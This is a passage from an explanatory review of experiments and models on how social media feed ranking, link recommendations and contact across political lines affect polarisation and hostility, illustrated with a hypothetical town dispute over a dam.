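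For both groups of users, however, ranking promoted activists from their own side more strongly than activists from the other side. A Democrat who switched ranking on would have seen a larger share of conservative posts overall, but among activists, ranking would have promoted liberals the most.

These figures describe exposure ties. Whether the new follow ties crossed party lines depends on who followed the additional conservative accounts. The change in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, which makes it more likely that the new ties were within groups. But 556 people are too few to split by party and assigned feed with any confidence. The experiment is good evidence that a feed ranker can change whom people follow, but it provides little evidence on whether the ranker makes the follow network more divided.

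A separate experiment on X changed affective polarisation by re-ranking hostile posts, so the lack of any change here doesn't mean that feeds can't affect it.

### What experiments on individuals miss

Both experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's unchanged. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that even a perfectly run experiment of this kind can't measure how ranking affects a whole society.

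One reason is interference between users, which also affects tests of link recommenders. If Ben shares a post that ranking showed him, it can reach Ana's chronological feed, which makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. Effects can also spread beyond the participants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends, so counting only the users who saw it would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect.

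Ranking can also change what people write. Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November 2026, that ranking rewards some messages and people who post learn which ones spread. Over time, this changes the supply of posts for everybody, including people who don't use a ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had made a similar point about the Meta experiment, whose design could not detect such changes.

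Suppose that 10% of posts about the dam attack the other side before the town's network introduces ranking. Ranking moves attacks up, so they make up 15% of a ranked feed and 10% of a chronological one. Users notice that attacks do well and write more of them, until they make up 20% of all posts. A ranked feed is then 25% attacks and a chronological one 20%. An experiment at either time would find that ranking adds five percentage points. But a typical user's feed has gone from 10% attacks to 25%, an increase of 15 points. The experiment would miss two-thirds of that effect.

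Clementson argues in a commentary that ranking has increased the number of attacks, but does not measure by how much. Members of Congress get more engagement when they attack. To show that ranking increased the number of attacks, though, researchers would have to compare what the same people post under different ranking systems, for long enough that those people could learn what gets engagement.

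The experiments also lasted only seven weeks or three months, while people build up their follows and form their opinions of politicians over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short withdrawal experiments to asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would lose very little of the language, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. The asymmetry on X is the kind of result we would expect if this comparison holds.

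Simulations can explore effects on a whole network, but they require more assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fitted a model to retweets of leading Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. For each month, the model first estimates which posts users see, based on how often each leading account posts and what similar users have retweeted. It then estimates which of those posts they retweet, based on their own past behaviour. To imitate a chronological feed, the researchers had the model show users only posts from accounts they had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted.

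The measure of segregation was the modularity of a network that links leading accounts with overlapping audiences. When everyone switched to the chronological feed, modularity fell in every simulation, by 0.11 on average. When only a random 10% of users switched, it still fell in 86% of simulations. The ranked feed concentrated people's attention on accounts popular with similar users, whereas the chronological feed spread it more evenly over the accounts they already retweeted. Users retweeted slightly less on average, although they retweeted more in about a third of the months.

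An experiment on individuals can't detect such a change in the modularity of the whole network. The simulation shows how a chronological feed could make a network less divided without changing each user's attitudes, but it is weaker evidence that this would happen on a real platform. The model's monthly modularity correlated only moderately with the real network's (0.61). Its users can't discover new accounts, so they can't form the lasting follows that Gauthier and colleagues consider important. Pisani and colleagues also took the leading accounts' posts as given, so the result leaves out any change in what those accounts post.

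Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to push experimental results towards zero. This expected bias is a reason not to treat a null result as proof that ranking is harmless, but it is not evidence of a large effect. Feedback can also work in the other direction, for example if attacks become more common and readers tire of them.

Assigning whole communities to the same feed would reduce the interference, as it would in tests of link recommenders. It would also give people who post mostly to others in their community a reason to adapt. Companies have long used such designs to test their own products, and researchers have run similar experiments with communities on Reddit and with municipalities. But ten thousand people in 50 communities give only 50 units to compare, and it is hard to split a divided network into communities that each contain both sides but have little contact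 with one another.

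## Whether contact across the divide reduces hostility

If a recommender got Ana to follow Finn, the town's network would become slightly less divided, but Ana might not think better of the dam's opponents. Some researchers expect that she would, and others expect the opposite.

Many studies have found that when members of rival groups meet, stereotypes can weaken and compromise becomes more likely. But someone who reads a message that conflicts with their views may think up counterarguments and end up more committed than before, which researchers call a backfire effect. Some of the simulations described earlier assume that contact softens people's views, and others assume that it backfires.

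Softening can also mean two things, and experiments have found both. Ana might come to like Finn without changing her mind about the dam, or accept some of his arguments without liking him any better.

### Politicians and newspapers

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested both expectations on Twitter. They pointed out that the evidence for softening came from in-person meetings, where seeing each other's faces and gestures can stop an argument from escalating.

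In October 2017, researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random group of the respondents $11 to follow a bot for a month, without saying what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from the other side's politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

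The experiment did not moderate the views of either party. Republicans who got the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which could easily be chance.

Bail and colleagues also report a much larger shift of 0.60 points among Republicans who answered every question about the tweets, and say that the effect grew with compliance. But this growth comes largely from the method. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans in the group that got the offer answered everything. The method assumes that the whole effect came from those 53, so it roughly divides the average shift by their share of the group, 17%. The larger figure is therefore not separate evidence that reading more of the tweets caused a stronger backfire.

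Bail and colleagues also measured policy views, not dislike of the other party. The bot changed more than the balance of opinion in people's feeds, and the researchers note that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the women and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted.

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, measured both policy views and dislike, using news outlets instead of a bot. The experiment recruited 37,494 American Facebook users in February and March 2018. The survey randomly offered them subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC and the New York Times, up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, or none. Nobody was paid to subscribe. About half of those offered outlets subscribed to at least one, and the share was 48% among those offered outlets from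 the other side.

Two months later, people offered subscriptions to the other side's outlets were slightly less hostile to the opposing party than people offered subscriptions to their own side's. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations on an index of affective polarisation, or 0.06 among those who subscribed. On a 0-to-100 scale of feelings towards each party, the gap between the two parties was 0.58 points smaller, or 0.96 among subscribers. By comparison, that gap grew by between 4 and 11 points in the United States from 1996 to 2016. Political opinions did not change measurably, and Levy found no sign that the offer backfired.

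Only 47% of participants took the final survey, and those who had received no offer were more likely to take it. This uneven dropout makes it hard to tell whether news from the other side reduced hostility or news from people's own side increased it. Levy's estimates suggest the former, but their range includes zero after adjustment for the dropout.

These two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, although *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* treats their results as conflicting. Only Levy reports an effect on hostility, so the conflict is about policy views, where one experiment found a small shift among Republicans and the other found none.

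Levy suggests that opposing politicians and commentators upset people more than newspapers do. That may be true, but Bail and colleagues' bots retweeted media organisations too. Levy also suggests that payment kept people in the bot study reading. A conservative who can't stand MSNBC would turn down a free subscription, but might put up with a liberal bot for the money. Since people can also refuse the offers link recommenders make, Levy's design is the better guide to the effects of those recommendations.

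### How much contact people got

Accepting an offer did not guarantee much contact. A browser extension recorded what 1,835 of Levy's participants saw on Facebook. In the first two weeks, people offered outlets from their own side saw 64 extra posts from them, while people offered outlets from the other side saw only 31. A typical participant saw more than 2,300 posts in that time, so the extra posts from opposing outlets made up little more than 1% of the total.

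Levy broke down the gap between 64 and 31 by cause. People accepted fewer outlets from the other side, and they seem to have used Facebook a little less after the offer. But the feed ranker accounted for the largest part, because it gave opposing outlets a smaller share of the feed even after people had subscribed to them. A link recommender could therefore lead Ana to follow Finn and still create few exposure ties.

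Facebook's ranker learns from behaviour, and people may have clicked less on outlets they had subscribed to only because a survey suggested them. The result therefore doesn't show that Facebook looked for opposing views and removed them. In the group that received no offer, the feed was no more one-sided than the outlets people had chosen for themselves. Levy attributes this to the unusual interest of people who seek out an opposing outlet, which leads the ranker to keep showing it.

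*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment in which Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups lower in the feed for some of 23,377 users, chosen at random. The change lasted three months around the 2020 election. Posts from sources in the political middle filled most of the freed space.

| Source of posts | Usual feed | Changed feed | Posts per day |
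|---|---|---|---|
| Own side | 53.7% | 36.2% | 143 → 92 |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% | about 68 → 92 |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% | about 55 → 71 |

People therefore saw about 16 more posts a day from the other side. But only 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed was political. If that share applied to these posts, about one of the 16 was political.

None of the study's eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed significantly. The researchers could rule out only effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, so their results may be compatible with Levy's effect of 0.03. However, they also calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations, so low precision probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that Levy's participants got political news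 written from the other side's point of view, while participants in this study got a few more posts of every kind from people and Pages on the other side.

The experiment also bears on Chitra and Musco's idea of fragile consensus, which implies that extra contact should matter most to people who have very little of it. About a fifth of US users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. The effects on attitudes did not differ significantly between people with very one-sided feeds and those with mixed feeds. This is evidence against the model's prediction, although even a one-sided feed may contain more opponents than the small number at which the model predicts large changes.

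Changing recommendations can produce even less contact than this. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants used a website that imitated YouTube. They watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Liberals and conservatives always began with a video from their own side. The slanted recommender offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched, while the balanced one offered two.

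Three experiments of this kind and a fourth with fixed playlists together had nearly 9,000 participants. Among the videos people chose to watch, slanted recommendations raised the liberal share by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, though, this is a change of between a quarter and a half of one video per person.

Attitudes hardly changed. The slanted recommender had a detectable effect on policy views in only one of the three experiments, the one about the minimum wage. There, it shifted views in a conservative direction, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The recommender had no detectable effect on feelings about the other party. In the fourth experiment, playlists that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than playlists that did not.

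Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence against the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise large numbers of people, but stress that sessions averaging 23 minutes are too short to measure the effects of years of viewing. The experiments are even weaker as a test of contact. Moderates who had to start with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who had to start with a liberal one. So the videos could persuade people a little, but the recommender changed too few of the videos they watched to make much difference.

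### The tone of the posts

The largest effects on hostility came from an experiment designed to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X, rather than how much contact they had across the divide. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election. A browser extension reordered each participant's "For You" feed before it reached the screen, so the researchers did not need X's cooperation.

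A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a biased reading of the facts. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

For the next week, hostile posts were moved far down the feed for one randomly assigned group, and extra ones were inserted for another. Compared with each group's own controls, exposure to hostile posts was 91% lower in the first group and 23% higher in the second. Based on participants' usual reading, that is very roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day in the first group and four more in the second.

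| Change on a 0-to-100 scale | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth to the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth to the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The intervals for the day after come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small or about twice as large as the estimates. But moving posts in opposite directions changed feelings in opposite directions, so chance is a less likely explanation. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

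Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two points to three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the shift was measured one day after the experiment, while the trend has lasted for decades. The effect on anger was no longer detectable in the final survey, and nobody has shown how long the effect on warmth lasts. All participants were partisans who already had some politics in their feeds.

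The hostile posts that the researchers inserted matched the participant's own views. Democrats, for example, saw more attacks on Republicans and felt colder towards them as a result. Feelings about the other side can therefore get worse without any more contact with it, through posts that would count as within-group exposure in a tally of ties.

Facebook's 2020 experiment may have had no effect on hostility partly because moving like-minded sources down the feed removed only about one uncivil post a day. Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of the feed far more, although the two teams defined hostile content differently, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

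Platforms might hesitate to rank hostile posts lower if users then engaged less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and expect any effect to be small. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the experiment was too small to tell whether this difference was due to chance.

### A stranger with something in common

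*Reducing opinion polarization* (Balietti, Getoor and colleagues, 2021) matched each participant with one other person, whereas the posts in all of the experiments above came from whoever happened to be in the feed or on the researchers' list. An algorithm varied how much the two had in common outside politics and whether they agreed on government redistribution of wealth. Each participant first saw a profile of the match that highlighted what they shared, then read a short personal essay in which the match argued for a position on redistribution. The two never talked, so the contact was milder than a conversation.

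Views on redistribution became less polarised among people with strong opinions as well as those with mild ones. Support for redistribution rose regardless of political leaning. Participants who felt close to their match were 86% more likely to move towards the match's view. However, the researchers did not assign closeness at random, so people who feel close to strangers may simply be easier to persuade.

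In Balietti and colleagues' study, people who read an essay by someone with opposite views moved closer in opinion but felt much less close to that person. Levy's participants kept their opinions and felt slightly warmer towards the other party. One possible reason for the difference is that Balietti's participants learned from the essay that a seemingly pleasant stranger disagreed with them. Levy's participants already knew which party they disliked, and may have learned that its supporters had reasons for their views.

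A platform could copy part of this design by displaying what two people have in common, as the network in Sun and Taylor's experiment did. If Ana learned that she and Gus went to the same school, and then read his post against the dam, she might be more willing to consider his argument. Balietti and colleagues' results suggest that she might also like him less after reading it than if he had posted about football.

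### Why the results can all be true

The experiments changed different things, and most of them measured only some of the possible effects.

| Experiment | What changed | Policy views | Feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Paid to follow opposing politicians and media | Republicans moved right | Not reported |
| Levy | Free offer of opposing news outlets | No clear change | Slightly warmer to the other party |
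| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | A third less from own side | No clear change | No clear change |
| Liu and colleagues | Slant of recommended videos | Little change | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Number of hostile posts | Not reported | Warmer with fewer, colder with more |
| Balietti and colleagues | Essay by a matched stranger | Closer together | Less close to an opponent |

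The effect of more contact also depends on its tone. Suppose each civil post by opponents of the dam makes Ana 0.1 points warmer towards them, and each insulting one makes her 0.3 points colder. If ten more of their posts appear in her feed and one is an insult, she becomes 0.6 points warmer. If five are insults, she becomes 1 point colder. If one post in four is an insult, the two effects cancel out, and a researcher would find no change in her warmth however many posts were added.

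The numbers are invented, and real reactions are unlikely to add up so neatly, but the example shows why there is no general answer to whether contact helps. It also shows why the feed ranker matters when a link recommender is meant to bring people together. If the ranker favours posts that provoke replies, Ana may follow ten reasonable opponents and see mostly their angriest posts.

No experiment described here varied the amount and the tone of contact separately. A browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used could do this with four groups. Two groups would see extra posts from the other side, civil for one group and hostile for the other. The remaining two would see the same number of extra civil or hostile posts from their own side. Comparing the two civil groups would show whether contact itself helps, and comparing the two hostile groups would show whether it matters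 which side hostile posts come from. Participants would need to rate both parties and state their policy views, preferably again some months later.

### When separate disputes line up

Petter Törnberg argued in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that even civil contact that brings people closer together might divide a society. In Törnberg's account, the problem is that digital media connect people with others far away, which lines up conflicts that used to cut across one another, rather than that people are isolated from opposing views.

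Suppose the town is divided over the dam, a road closure, a school merger and a wind farm. Each dispute splits the town in half, and people's views on one are unrelated to their views on the others. Two people who disagree about the dam then have only a one in eight chance of disagreeing about all three of the others. Ana and Finn disagree about the dam but both want the road closed, so they have a reason to stay on good terms.

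Now suppose Ana and Finn start spending their evenings online with people from all over the country. Elsewhere, people who support dams also tend to support wind farms and oppose road closures. Ana gets on best with people who share her view of dams and gradually picks up their other opinions. Finn does the same on the opposing side. Ana and Finn now disagree on all of these issues, even though every exchange made the two people in it more alike.

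In Törnberg's model, local contact leaves a patchwork of conflicts that cut across one another, and contact beyond the local area aligns these conflicts along party lines. The ties can be within or between groups, so the share of ties that cross groups would not reveal this process.

The experiments test this argument only indirectly. Facebook's comes closest, because several of its measures recorded how consistently people took one side across issues, social groups and candidates. None of these measures changed significantly. The largest estimate was a rise of 0.056 standard deviations in the consistency of people's votes and their views of candidates. Törnberg would expect a rise if posts from more distant sources replaced posts from friends, but the experiment sorted sources by politics, not distance, so it is unclear whether such a replacement happened.

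The Republicans in Bail and colleagues' study became more conservative on a ten-question scale covering a range of policies, which looks like the alignment Törnberg describes. But the mechanism seems different, because they moved away from the messages they read, whereas people in Törnberg's model become more like those they interact with. In Balietti and colleagues' experiment, people did move towards strangers, but their views on redistribution came closer together. Because the experiment measured views on only that issue, it can't show whether several issues are lining up.

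Levy's finding that contact slightly reduced hostility is compatible with Törnberg's argument, because Törnberg describes a change in a whole society, while Levy measured individuals over two months. Contact could make each person a little warmer in the short run and still align people's opinions over ten years. The experiments done so far therefore offer little evidence for or against the argument. Geographic closeness was the strongest predictor of follow ties in *Who Follows Whom*, which gives some reason to doubt that distant contacts have replaced local ones. However, feeds full of strangers' posts could still make exposure much less local than follows.

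A platform could test the argument by suggesting local accounts to one random group of users and distant accounts to another, with the same share of opponents in both. After a year, researchers could check how well a person's view on one issue predicted their views on the others. If Törnberg is right, it should predict them better in the group given distant accounts. The choice of link recommender would then matter even when the share of cross-group ties is the same. A friend-of-a-friend system might suggest Finn to Ana because they both know Ben, while a system that favours popular accounts might suggest a national campaigner against dams. Each would add one tie between groups, but only Finn is likely to agree with Ana about the road.
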